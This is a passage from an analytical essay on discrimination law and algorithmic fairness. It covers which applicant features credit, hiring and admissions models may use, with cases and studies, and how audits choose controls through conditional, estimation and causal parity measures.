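Employers have the weakest case for using credit history. An official of the credit bureau TransUnion told Oregon legislators in 2010 that the company had no research linking credit reports to job performance or fraud. Illinois bars most employers from using credit history, with exceptions for banks and for certain jobs, such as those handling large sums of money. Federal law has no such ban, and the EEOC lost its main test case, *EEOC v. Kaplan* (2014). The appeals court noted that the EEOC ran credit checks on its own applicants. It rejected the agency's evidence because the expert had asked five people to guess applicants' race from driving-licence photographs, a method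 the court found unreliable.

In *Deleting a Signal*, Bartik and Nelson found that state bans on employer credit checks lowered Black job-seekers' chances of finding work by about 3 percentage points, an effect that opponents of the checks had not expected. They attribute the drop to employers falling back on interviews and other methods that are less accurate for Black applicants, some of whom had been helped by a clean credit report.

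### Criminal record

Past offending predicts future offending, but less so as time passes. Blumstein and Nakamura (2009) followed people first arrested in New York at 18. After about four years without another arrest, those arrested for burglary were no more likely to be arrested than others their age. For robbery, this took nearly eight years. An employer that treats a conviction from 20 years ago like one from last year therefore ignores recency, which is most of what makes the record informative.

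Reoffending also differs from poor job performance. Minor, Persico and Weiss (2018), in *Criminal Background and Job Performance*, compared employees with and without criminal records in call centres and similar workplaces. Those with records were much less likely to resign and no more likely to lose their jobs involuntarily. They were slightly more likely to be dismissed for misconduct, but only in sales. An employer could cite the misconduct finding to justify considering criminal records for sales posts, but not for customer-service posts.

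Shannon and colleagues (2017) estimated that 8 per cent of all American adults, but 33 per cent of Black men, had a felony conviction by 2010. In *Green v. Missouri Pacific Railroad* (1975), a federal appeals court struck down a railway's refusal to hire anyone convicted of more than a minor traffic offence. The rule excluded 5.3 per cent of Black applicants and 2.2 per cent of white ones. The acceptance rate for Black applicants was thus about 97 per cent of the rate for white applicants, which would pass the four-fifths test, but the courts considered the seriousness of the offence, the time since, and the nature of the job instead.

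In *El v. SEPTA* (2007), Philadelphia's transit authority had barred a man from driving disabled passengers because of a murder conviction 40 years earlier, when he was a teenager. The appeals court said such a policy must distinguish applicants who pose an unacceptable risk from those who do not, and it was uneasy about the authority's thin reasoning. The man lost because he had offered no expert to contradict the authority's. The Office of Legal Counsel would relieve employers of much of the work of justifying such policies by presuming that background checks are job-related.

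British law gives more weight to the time since a conviction. Under the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, many convictions become "spent" after a set period, and most employers may not then refuse someone a job because of them. Jobs with children or vulnerable adults are exceptions. For most jobs, Parliament therefore decides when a conviction stops being relevant, rather than leaving that to the employer and its model.

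Employers who defend criminal record checks argue that hiding records can increase racial discrimination, a concern some of their critics share. Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 fictional applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after "ban the box" laws, which remove the question about convictions from application forms. At employers that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7 per cent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 43 per cent more afterwards. The employers appear to have used race to guess who had a record. That is disparate treatment, which is already unlawful, so the finding supports enforcing the law as much as it supports keeping the question. A model without conviction data might likewise use first names or postcodes to predict who has a record.

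### Employment gaps

Employers assume that people who have been out of work have lost skills or lack commitment. In a 2021 survey by Fuller and colleagues at Harvard Business School, almost half the companies filtered out applicants for middle-skilled jobs who had an employment gap of more than six months. There is little evidence that this filter works. Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2019) combined dozens of studies of work experience before hiring and found an average correlation with later job performance of only about 0.06. They studied total experience rather than recent gaps, but the weak correlation suggests that a gap of a few months is unlikely to predict performance much better.

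Recruiters react to the reason for an employment gap as well as its length. The sociologist Katherine Weisshaar (2018) sent out applications from fictional parents with identical skills. Employed mothers got callbacks from 15.3 per cent of employers, mothers who had lost their jobs from 9.7 per cent, and mothers who had stayed at home with children from 4.9 per cent. Lost skills cannot explain the difference between the last two groups, since both had been out of work for equally long. Weisshaar argues that employers see parents who chose to stay at home as less committed. The figures for fathers were similar, but many more mothers than fathers stay at home.

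A British claimant could easily show that filtering out applicants with employment gaps puts women at a disadvantage. In *Dobson v North Cumbria* (2021), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that tribunals must recognise, without fresh proof in each case, that women carry more of the burden of childcare. The employer would then have to justify the filter. New York City law goes further and forbids an employer to reject applicants because they are unemployed, unless it has a substantial job-related reason.

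An employment gap matters in some jobs. A surgeon who has not operated for five years may need retraining, and a hospital would be negligent to ignore that. But the hospital can test the surgeon's current skill, just as an employer can test an electrician's. The case for using gaps as a feature is strongest where testing is impossible, and few hiring models are used only in such settings.

Employers do not seem to assume the worst when a CV hides employment gaps, although they did when applications left out criminal records. Kristal and colleagues (2023) sent 9,022 applications to British employers. CVs that hid a gap by listing the number of years in each job instead of the dates received about 15 per cent more callbacks than CVs that showed the gap.

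### Language and place of birth

An employer may require a language needed for the job. In *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989), a Filipino applicant came top of 721 candidates in a written test for a clerk's job, but his interviewers turned him down because they found his accent hard to understand. A federal appeals court accepted that speaking clearly to the public was part of the work. The ruling is risky because listeners who dislike an accent may report that they cannot understand it, and the city had not tested whether the public could. First language is much harder to defend than fluency because it indicates people's origin rather than their ability, and the Finnish tribunal rejected its use in credit scoring on that ground.

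Place of birth has no comparable use in most jobs. Its defenders rely on legal duties, such as banks' duty to check identities. The lender gave this reason for its extra identity check in *Jyske Finans*, where the EU's Court of Justice refused to treat country of birth as ethnic origin. The court reasoned that ethnic origin depends on several factors, including language, religion and culture, and that people born in one country may belong to different ethnic groups. It also rejected the claim of indirect discrimination, because the check applied to everyone born outside the EU and the Nordic area and so did not single out a *particular* ethnic group.

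Under the second part of that reasoning, a lender that burdened only people born in Bosnia would face a greater legal risk than one that burdened nearly all foreigners, even though the second lender would harm more people.

The court took a less restrictive approach in case C-417/23, decided on 18 December 2025. Danish law classifies public-housing estates partly by their residents' income, education, employment and convictions. If an estate does badly on these measures and more than half its residents are "immigrants and their descendants from non-Western countries", it can become a "transformation area", where the landlord must cut family housing to 40 per cent of the homes and tenants may lose their leases. An equally poor estate with fewer such residents is not subject to this requirement.

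Denmark argued that "non-Western" is not an ethnic group, since it covers people from most of the world. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advised the court, answered that the legislature had itself treated them as a single group defined by origin. The court left the final decision to the Danish judges, but it held that the law would be direct discrimination if it treated residents worse because of the ethnic origin of most people on their estate, and could otherwise be indirect discrimination. A model that groups countries of birth into broad categories could face the same objection, so its developers should not rely on *Jyske Finans* alone.

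### Features chosen to help disadvantaged groups

Colleges and schools sometimes favour applicants from poor neighbourhoods, or ask for an essay on hardship, partly because they hope to admit more Black and Latino students. Whether this is lawful in the United States depends on how courts treat a race-neutral feature chosen with race in mind.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (*SFFA*, 2023), the Supreme Court ended the use of race itself in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court found that the universities' aims, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a court to measure. It reasoned that because places were limited, an advantage for some applicants had to be a disadvantage for others. It also found that the programmes had no end date and assumed that students of one race think alike.

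The Court still allowed universities to consider an applicant's essay "discussion of how race affected his or her life", provided that they reward a quality such as courage and not race itself. It also warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". Hellman notes that this makes it unclear when a decision is based on race in the forbidden sense. An admissions reader who admires how an applicant dealt with racism is giving weight to an experience the applicant would not have had if she were white.

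The Department of Justice's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025), the July memorandum from Attorney General Bondi, takes a broad view of the indirect route. It treats a neutral criterion as legally problematic if an institution selects it because it correlates with a protected characteristic, or adopts it intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. Its examples include:

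- requirements for "lived experience" that in practice assess a candidate's racial background;
- recruitment in areas or institutions chosen mainly for their racial make-up;
- essays on overcoming obstacles, if readers favour experiences "intrinsically tied to protected characteristics".

The third example is hard to reconcile with *SFFA*, since the Court allowed applicants to write about racial discrimination. The Department could reply that it objects only to using the essay as a substitute for race.

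Under the Department of Justice's guidance, whether a feature is legitimate depends more on the motive for using it than on the feature itself. A scholarship may reward financial hardship if the university applies the criterion to everyone without demographic goals, but it becomes suspect if the university chose the criterion to increase the share of a racial group. The Department also advises institutions to check neutral criteria for proxy effects and to record their legitimate reasons for using them. The advice is not binding, but the Department warned that institutions could lose federal grants for unlawful practices. In September 2025 the College Board, which runs the SAT, withdrew Landscape, a tool that showed admissions officers the income, education and crime levels of an applicant's neighbourhood but contained no information on race. The College Board cited changing federal and state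 policy on the use of demographic and geographic information.

The leading case on such policies concerned Thomas Jefferson High School (TJ), a selective public school in Virginia. The school board dropped the entrance exams, reserved places for top pupils from every local middle school, and gave extra credit to pupils who were poor, were learning English or came from middle schools that had sent few pupils to TJ. Application readers did not know applicants' race. According to JD Supra's *The Race to Diversity in School*, Asian American applicants had previously received between 65 and 75 per cent of offers. Under the new policy they received 54.36 per cent and made up slightly less than half of the applicants.

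Parents sued, and a trial judge ruled for them. The Court of Appeals (2023) reversed the decision, finding neither a disparate impact on Asian Americans nor an intention to discriminate against them. The first finding depends on what the new results are compared with. The school made 550 offers:

| Comparison | Offers to Asian Americans |
|---|---|
| Actual result under the new policy | 299 |
| If offers matched a 48% share of applicants | 264 |
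| If they had kept 70% of offers, as before | 385 |

Asian Americans received about 86 fewer places under the new policy than under the old one. But Judge Robert King, quoted by Education Week (2023), pointed out that they had "greater success in securing admission" than any other group. American courts normally assess disparate impact by comparing groups' selection rates, as King did. He also objected that comparing the policy with its predecessor would turn the old results into a quota that no school could change.

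Critics think the ordinary comparison is wrong for a claim about intent. Verdict's *Fourth Circuit High School Case from Virginia Offers Controversial and Seemingly Dubious* (2023) doubts only the court's finding on impact, one of two findings that were each enough to defeat the parents. Suppose an employer deliberately made its test harder for women, who had been passing at twice the men's rate, until the two rates were equal. Comparing pass rates would show no harm, though many women would have lost jobs because of their sex. When the Supreme Court declined to hear *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*, Alito (2024) made the same objection, complaining in a passage quoted by The Hill that the ruling allows intentional discrimination "so long as it is not too severe".

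On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide this point in a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that pupils enter a lottery if they score well enough on standardised tests, and that pupils at more affluent schools, where Asian Americans are concentrated, need higher scores. The lower courts dismissed the parents' claim because Asian Americans were not under-represented compared with their share of applicants. The district calls its plan "a colorblind lottery". According to Law360's *Supreme Court To Tackle Admissions Bias Circuit Split*, the justices had turned away two similar cases since *SFFA*.

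The question is whether people who challenge a neutral policy must show that their group makes up a smaller share of successful applicants than of all applicants. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, argues that they should not have to. Under existing precedent, the government must normally show that it would have adopted the same policy anyway if there is evidence of a discriminatory motive. Somin, whose wife was one of the lawyers for the TJ parents, fears that the lower courts' rule would permit deliberate discrimination against any minority that does well. A ruling for the parents would revive their lawsuit without deciding whether the admissions plan is unlawful.

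Whatever the baseline, defenders of race-neutral plans can reply that *Feeney* forbids a policy that legislators adopt because of its *adverse* effects on a group, and that a board that wants to open a school to poor pupils need not want to exclude anyone. Judge Toby Heytens, who agreed with King, pointed out that conservative justices had promoted race-neutral plans as the alternative to racial preferences. In *SFFA*, Justice Thomas wrote that such policies might bring the same benefits without the harms. Hellman and the law professor Sonja Starr have argued that race-neutral plans are constitutional, while Brian Fitzpatrick has argued that proxies adopted to get round a ban on preferences are unconstitutional.

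The opponents' best answer is that places are limited, so a school that adopts a criterion to raise one group's share must expect another group's share to fall. *SFFA* treated raising one share and lowering the other as the same act. But by that reasoning, a plan would also be unlawful if the school wanted racial diversity and had good educational reasons for every part of the plan. A court could avoid this result by asking whether the school would have chosen the same criteria without any racial aim.

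Evidence from England gives only partial support to a common argument for these plans, that good grades from a poor area show more ability than the same grades from a rich one. In 2014 the funding council for English universities found that students from state schools did better at university than privately educated students with the same grades, but that students from disadvantaged areas did slightly worse than others with the same grades. A university that favours applicants from such areas therefore needs a different reason, such as widening opportunity. A model trained only to predict degree results might count a poor postcode against the applicant.

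### What lay people choose

Judges and regulators have settled few of these questions, so some researchers have asked the people whom the models judge. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, analysed the choices of 26 people without AI expertise. They saw a model that sorts applicants into good and bad credit using 20 features, and chose the ones on which it should not discriminate. On average they picked about six. The most popular were:

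| Feature | People who chose it (of 26) |
|---|---|
| Gender | 21 |
| Being a foreign worker | 21 |
| Age | 20 |
| Telephone | 15 |
| Number of dependents | 12 |
| Purpose of the loan | 10 |

The only feature that nobody chose was the amount of credit. Sixteen people said that protected or sensitive features were irrelevant to repayment, and twelve objected to judging people by inherent traits or social labels. Eight gave nearly the opposite reason for protecting features such as the loan's purpose, saying that people should be free to make their own choices and that a model should not prejudge them.

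Selecting a feature in this exercise did not always mean that the model should ignore it. Some people selected job or credit history, for instance, while accepting that these bear on someone's finances. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked more directly by helping 18 people write their own fairness rules for a similar credit model. Half named features that the model should not use at all, including the telephone as well as gender and foreign-worker status. Eight would have allowed certain features as inputs if they had little or no weight.

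They disagreed about credit history, which lawyers treat as one of the safest inputs in lending. One person wanted it to count for more than any other feature. Another wanted it to count for less than savings or the state of the applicant's current account. A third rejected gender, telephone and purpose but could accept age, reasoning that some age groups carry a higher risk.

The groups were small and recruited mostly through a university in Glasgow. The researchers had also explained legally protected features to them beforehand, which may have made gender and age more prominent. The dataset is unusual too, because it comes from West German loans of the 1970s, when having a telephone in one's name was some evidence of a household's stability. One person in the first group called the telephone feature "nonsense", which is a fair judgement about lending today but may not have been in the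 1970s.

A larger survey suggests that people apply similar principles to predictions of reoffending. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2018) asked 576 people about features that courts might use to make these predictions. Most accepted the use of the defendant's own criminal history but rejected the use of that of family and friends. Their answers followed largely from their views on a few properties of each feature, including its relevance, its reliability and whether the defendant had chosen it.

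### What the disputes turn on

People who disagree about a feature often accept the same statistics and differ over one of four things.

Credit history seems fairer to use than place of birth because most people have some control over their credit record, while nobody chooses where they are born. But the law does not follow this principle consistently. It protects religion, which people can change, and lets employers test for talents that people are born with. Control can also count against using a feature, as it did for people who did not want a bank to judge the purpose of a loan because the borrower chooses it.

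People disagree about whether a feature must have a causal connection to the outcome or only predict it. A missed payment has an obvious connection to a refused loan but not to a car accident. Someone who requires a causal connection will therefore allow lenders, but not insurers, to use credit history, while someone who only requires it to be predictive within each racial group will allow both to use it.

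Some features are disputed because they reflect past injustice. Segregation affected where people live, and unequal policing affected who has a criminal record. If that history disqualifies a feature, it may disqualify income too, and lenders could hardly operate without considering income. Some people would instead count living in a poor neighbourhood in an applicant's favour, a practice now before the Supreme Court.

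Whether employers can check criminal records affects who is wrongly rejected. Employers that check will reject some people who would never have offended again, while employers that cannot check may reject Black applicants who have no record. Researchers can estimate the size of both groups, but someone still has to decide how many errors of one kind to accept to prevent one of the other.

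## Which features an audit should hold equal

An auditor who compares an employer's hiring rates for two groups will usually find a gap, and the employer will usually answer that one group was better qualified. To test that answer, the auditor compares the hiring rates of people from the two groups who have the same qualifications. The result depends on which features the auditor counts as qualifications.

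### Statistical and conditional parity

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires a model's average prediction to be the same for every group. Sargeant and Magnusson write it as

E[p̂(y | x) | x_p] = E[p̂(y | x)],

where E is an average over people and x_p is the protected attribute. Conditional parity requires equality only among people with the same legally grounded features, x_l:

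E[p̂(y | x) | x_l, x_p] = E[p̂(y | x) | x_l].

An auditor who studies decisions instead of predictions can compare selection rates in the same two ways.

Suppose an employer is filling maintenance jobs for which an electrician's licence is useful but not compulsory. Five hundred people apply from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Licence holders | 300 | 150 |
| Licence holders hired | 240 (80%) | 120 (80%) |
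| Other applicants | 200 | 350 |
| Other applicants hired | 80 (40%) | 140 (40%) |
| Hired overall | 320 (64%) | 260 (52%) |

The overall hiring rates differ by 12 percentage points, so statistical parity fails. Conditional parity holds because the employer hires licence holders at the same rate from both groups, and also hires applicants without a licence at the same rate from both groups. The whole gap arises because group A has twice as many licence holders.

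Holding a feature equal can also reveal a gap. Suppose instead that group B has 300 licence holders and group A has 150, and that the employer hires 260 people from each group. Among licence holders, it hires 80 per cent of group A but only 67 per cent of group B. Among other applicants, it hires 40 per cent of group A but only 30 per cent of group B. Statistical parity holds, although the employer treats group B worse at both levels of qualification.

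Examples like these explain why *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* describes the four-fifths rule, a comparison of raw selection rates, as a crude test that both flags and misses too much. American courts often hold some qualifications equal by choosing whom to count before they calculate any rates. In *Wards Cove*, quoted in *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources*, the Supreme Court said that a disparate-impact case should generally start by comparing the people in the jobs with "the qualified persons in the labor market". An auditor who counts only applicants with a licence has already decided that the licence is a legitimate requirement.

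### The same numbers with a biased rating

Suppose the employer uses a rating from a past supervisor instead of the licence. Three hundred people in group A and 150 in group B have a good rating, and the employer hires 80 per cent of people with good ratings and 40 per cent of the rest. Every number in the table stays the same, and an auditor who holds the rating equal again finds no gap.

But suppose that 300 people in each group did good work, and that supervisors gave good ratings to all 300 in group A but only 150 in group B. The employer hires 80 per cent of the good workers in group A. In group B it hires 120 of the 150 with good ratings and 60 of the 150 without, or 60 per cent of the good workers. Good workers in group B are therefore 20 percentage points less likely to be hired. The rating is a tainted variable because it reflects the supervisors' discrimination, and adjusting for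 it hides that discrimination.

In this case the raw gap of 12 points is a better guide than the adjusted gap of zero. The hiring records are identical in the two examples, so to learn this the auditor needs outside evidence, such as how often each person's work passed inspection.

Biased ratings can also be what a model is trained to predict, as when Isley and colleagues trained models on admissions scores biased against women. If an audit holds such a model's score equal when comparing applicants, its comparison is biased too.

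### Omitted and included variables

An auditor who ignored the licence would wrongly blame the employer for the gap. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The opposite mistake, which the law professor Ian Ayres named included-variable bias, is to hold equal something that does not justify a difference in treatment. In Ayres's example, *Griggs*, an expert who compared Black and white employees with the same diplomas would have found nothing wrong at Duke Power, even though the workers were challenging the diploma rule.

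Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, turn this into a small model. Half the employees are Black, half have diplomas, and experience is spread evenly in every group. The company promotes only people with diplomas, and their chance of promotion rises with experience from 0 to 1. If an analyst holds experience and diploma equal, the racial gap in promotion is zero. If the analyst holds only experience equal, the gap is

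ρ / 2,

where ρ is the correlation between being Black and having a diploma. If 30 per cent of Black employees and 70 per cent of white employees have diplomas, ρ is −0.4, and the company promotes 15 per cent of Black employees and 35 per cent of white ones.

Both calculations are correct, but they are relevant to different legal questions. The first suggests that the company applied its rule without regard to race, which matters for disparate treatment. The second measures the unequal effect of a rule unrelated to the job, which matters for disparate impact. Jung and colleagues conclude that a "kitchen sink" regression, which includes every available control, is a reasonable first test for intentional discrimination but generally the wrong test for disparate impact.

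*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), a paper that was later revised, proposes holding equal only the estimated risk or value that the decision is supposed to be based on. It applies this method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. An officer may frisk, or pat down, someone who seems to be carrying a weapon. Officers frisked 44 per cent of the white people they stopped, 57 per cent of the Black people and 58 per cent of the Hispanic people.

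The researchers first took the 2008 and 2009 stops that had led to a frisk and trained a model to predict whether the officer found a weapon. They used the model to estimate the risk for everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011, including people whom nobody frisked. They then fitted

Pr(frisk | group, risk) = logit⁻¹(θ_group + g(risk)),

where g lets the chance of a frisk vary with risk, logit⁻¹ converts the sum into a probability, and θ measures what remains of the difference between groups. The results depended heavily on what they held equal:

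| Held equal | Odds of a frisk, compared with white people |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 times as high |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | About 1.2 times |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | About 2 times |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 times for Black people, 1.6 for Hispanic people |

The disparity grows when risk is held equal because the white people whom officers stopped were more likely to be carrying a weapon (an estimated 2.7 per cent, against 1.5 per cent of Black people and 1.7 per cent of Hispanic people). It shrinks in the regression with every control because those controls include reasons such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some groups but which barely predict weapons. The researchers had left out hair and eye colour as obvious proxies for race, but the remaining controls still masked some of the disparity.

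They also built artificial data in which race played no part in the decision to frisk, but officers responded to features that had little to do with weapons. By construction, the odds of being frisked at equal risk were 1.6 times as high for Black people and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people as for white people. The regression with every control showed almost no difference, while the risk-based method recovered the correct figures.

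Officers may notice things they never write down, which would make the risk estimates wrong. The disparity remained even when the researchers supposed that a hidden factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. A single measure of the disparity can still be misleading. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than equally low-risk Black people, but the order reversed at high risk, so which group fared worse depends on how the analyst averages across risk levels.

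This method suits frisks unusually well because they have one lawful purpose, officer safety, and the outcome is easy to record. An employer has several purposes, and if it measures performance by supervisors' ratings, their bias enters the risk estimate and the auditor counts the resulting disparity as justified. With this method, the auditor doesn't have to judge dozens of features one by one, but the audit's validity depends on the choice of target.

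### Tainted variables in pay cases

American courts have faced this problem most often in pay disputes. A claimant's expert typically fits a regression of salary on sex or race and other variables, and the employer's expert attacks the choice of variables. Hersch and Bullock discuss this practice in *The Use and Misuse of Econometric Evidence in Employment Discrimination Cases*.

The leading decision is *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986). Black employees of North Carolina's agricultural extension service earned several hundred dollars a year less than white colleagues with the same education, job title and length of service. The lower court refused to consider the employees' regression because it left out other factors, such as differences between counties. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Petitioners* (1985) argued that a regression must control for the factors that normally affect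 salary before it can establish a claim. The Supreme Court held that omitting a variable normally affects how persuasive a regression is, rather than whether a court may consider it.

In an earlier dispute involving Black drug-enforcement agents, the Justice Department objected that the statistics omitted published civil-service requirements, and it asked the Court to decide whether such statistics could prove discrimination against a whole class. Employers have an interest in adding controls, since each one may explain away some of the gap.

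Women doctors at Yeshiva University's medical school raised the opposite complaint. Both sides agreed that pay should depend on experience, publications and department. The university also wanted to hold academic rank equal, because it might reflect aspects of productivity that no other variable captured. The women replied that because what rank measured was so vague, it could also reflect bias. If the university had promoted men more readily, comparing women only with men of the same rank would hide part of the discrimination. They wanted rank included only if clear evidence showed that the university had consistently applied neutral standards.

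The trial judge in *Sobel v. Yeshiva University* found that promotions had been based on merit and accepted rank as a control. In 1988 the appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had not properly considered *Bazemore*. Judge George Pratt wrote in the opinion that leaving out an important variable can make a fair difference look like sex discrimination, while including an extraneous one can "mask the effect of sex".

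The next year the same appeals court, in *Ottaviani v. State University of New York*, asked whether rank was tainted by discrimination at the university being sued, and accepted the trial court's finding that it was not. This approach is sensible because discrimination in promotion at one university is little evidence of it at another. But it helps employers, since claimants may need to prove discrimination in promotion before they can show discrimination in pay. The women in *Craik v. Minnesota State University Board* had challenged their ranks as well as their pay. Holding rank equal in such a case assumes that the ranks were fair, which is one of the questions the court has to decide.

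Leaving out a doubtful control also carries legal risk. In 1989, Virginia Commonwealth University ran a regression that showed a difference of $1,354 between men's and women's pay after controlling for permissible factors. A second regression in 1991 showed a difference of $1,982. Neither controlled for performance in teaching, research and service, on which departments based annual raises. The university gave women pay increases, and a group of male professors sued. In 1996, a federal appeals court held that they were entitled to a trial on whether the study should have included performance.

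The UK Supreme Court dealt with a similar question in *Naeem v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017). The prison service paid chaplains more for longer service, but it had employed Muslim chaplains only since 2002, so they earned less on average. Comparing only chaplains who had started since 2002 would remove the gap, but the court held that the comparison should include everyone whom the pay scale affected. It treated length of service as a possible justification at the next stage. The employer won because the tribunal had been entitled to find the scale proportionate while the service moved to a shorter one.

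The British approach has an advantage for auditors because the gap stays visible in the first calculation and the employer has to defend the feature that explains it. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) gives American judges a related question to ask: what evidence shows that an explanatory variable affects the outcome and "is not affected by endogeneity"? A variable is endogenous if it partly results from whatever the analyst is trying to measure, as rank does if sex affects promotion.

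### Explained and unexplained disparity

Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders, in *Quantifying Explainable Discrimination and Removing Illegal Discrimination in Automated Decision Making* (2013), divide the total gap into two parts. Write e for a feature that the analyst accepts as an explanation. The explained part is

Σ P*(hired | e) × [P(e | A) − P(e | B)],

where the sum runs over the values of e, and P* is the plain average of the two groups' hiring rates at that value. The rest of the gap is unexplained. In the licence example, the explained part is 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.3) + 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.7), which is the full 12 points.

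P* matters when the employer treats the groups differently. Suppose it hires only 60 per cent of group B's licence holders, with everything else as before. Group B's overall rate falls to 46 per cent and the gap grows to 18 points. The split then depends on whose hiring rates the analyst treats as normal:

| Hiring rates used | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's | 12 points | 6 points |
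| Group B's | 6 points | 12 points |
| Average of the two | 9 points | 9 points |

Kamiran and colleagues average the two groups' rates because neither is obviously right. A pooled rate would be closer to the rate of whichever group was larger at that value of e, and so would carry over some of the existing bias. Their choice is reasonable, but a court that thought group A's treatment was the proper standard would want the first row.

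They call the unexplained part "illegal discrimination", which is too strong because some of it may come from a lawful feature missing from the data. The explained part may also be unlawful if the feature that explains it is a biased rating. They leave the choice of explanatory features to the law or to experts in the field.

### Estimation parity

Two groups can also differ in risk after an auditor has held every recorded legitimate feature equal. Requiring equal predictions would then make the model wrong about at least one of them. Sargeant and Magnusson therefore compare errors instead of predictions. With ε as the gap between a person's estimated and true probability, conditional estimation parity requires

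E[ε | x_p, x_l] = E[ε | x_l].

They measure departures from it by the absolute difference

ω = |E[ε | x_l, x_p] − E[ε | x_l]|.

Suppose every applicant in a comparison has the same income, debts and credit history:

| True default risk (A, B) | Predicted risk (A, B) | Conditional parity | Conditional estimation parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10% | 10%, 14% | Fails | Fails |
| 10%, 14% | 10%, 14% | Fails | Holds |
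| 10%, 14% | 12%, 12% | Holds | Fails |

If the true risks are equal, as in the first row, the two tests agree. In the third row, the lender satisfies conditional parity by overstating group A's risk and understating group B's. Sargeant and Magnusson warn that forcing equal predictions where a real difference exists, as with age in financial services, can harm the protected group and may be unlawful.

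The second row is harder to accept than it looks in the table, because a lender that gets those accurate predictions by using sex as an input has probably discriminated directly in most British settings, however small its errors. Estimation parity is useful for judging a model that already complies with the ban on direct discrimination, but it cannot replace that ban.

The true probabilities are also unknown. An auditor can compare predictions with recorded defaults, but applicants whom the lender refused have no repayment record. In the Finnish credit case, Sargeant and Magnusson use the tribunal's conclusion instead. The ombudsman had evidence that the scoring system ranked Finnish and Swedish speakers differently even with legitimate features held equal. On Sargeant and Magnusson's account, the tribunal decided that the two groups should have no legitimate difference in creditworthiness,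 so the difference in scores had to be error. The test is easy to apply here only because the tribunal's decision replaces the unknown probabilities.

### Permitted and forbidden paths

A causal diagram shows how a gap arises, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The licence example is a chain:

group → licence → hiring.

The rating example needs a second cause of the rating:

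group → rating ← quality of work, and rating → hiring.

Kilbertus and colleagues, in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), let the analyst label a variable in a causal diagram as *resolving* if the protected attribute influences it in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. A decision shows "unresolved discrimination" if a path of arrows runs from the protected attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. An employer therefore passes if the protected attribute affects hiring only through a licence that the analyst has labelled as resolving. The same pattern of hiring fails if the effect runs through a rating that the analyst has not labelled as resolving.

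They also define *proxy variables*, which the analyst labels as unacceptable stand-ins for the attribute. A predictor R avoids proxy discrimination through P if setting P to different values makes no difference to its distribution:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′.

The first test treats every path from the attribute as suspect until someone justifies it, while the second treats every path as acceptable until someone objects to a variable on it. Like a burden of proof, the choice of test determines who has to make the case. Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are closer to the first test, since the employer must justify a practice once a claimant has shown its effect.

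Labelling whole variables can be too blunt. Suppose group B also had fewer good workers because employers had given its members less experience. The rating would reflect both a real difference in work and the supervisors' bias. Path-specific methods separate the two by changing the group along only some arrows. In the original rating example, the analyst keeps everyone's quality of work fixed and asks how supervisors would have rated group B's workers if they had belonged to group A. All 300 good workers would get good ratings, and group B's hiring rate would rise from 52 to 64 per cent. The arrow from group to rating accounts for all 12 points. The method needs a measure of work quality that supervisors did not distort, and an employer with such a measure would have less need for the ratings.

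Plečko and Bareinboim offer a general template in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2024). It has a protected attribute, variables that the attribute affects, and other variables that merely go along with it, such as age when older workers happen to be disproportionately men. The template divides a gap between groups into three effects:

total gap = direct + indirect + spurious,

with signs arranged so that a positive part widens the gap. The direct effect goes straight from the attribute to the decision, the indirect effect passes through variables such as the licence, and the spurious effect comes from variables such as age. In the licence example the parts are 0, 12 and 0.

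The analyst then names a "business necessity set", the variables through which a difference may lawfully arise. The 12 points are acceptable if the set contains the licence, but the employer has to remove them if the set is empty. Plečko and Bareinboim use these sets in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* to connect two fairness measures that researchers often treat as competing. The requirement is close to statistical parity when the set is empty. A set that contains every variable allows predictions to differ between groups as much as outcomes do, and other sets give requirements between these extremes.

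They also limit how far a model may use a permitted variable. Suppose that a licence raises someone's chance of good performance by 10 percentage points, and that 60 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B have one. The licence then justifies a gap of 3 points between the groups' average predictions. A model that added 40 points for a licence would produce a gap of 12 points through this permitted variable, 9 of them unwarranted. An audit that only held the licence equal would miss this excess, because the model would add the same 40 points for a licence in both groups.

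The borrowed legal name can mislead, though. An employer has to prove business necessity in court, whereas putting a variable in the set means assuming it is necessary without proving it.

### Whether race and sex are separate causes

In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the diagrams themselves, specifically to the arrow from an applicant's sex to the department she applies to, which appears in nearly every discussion of university admissions.

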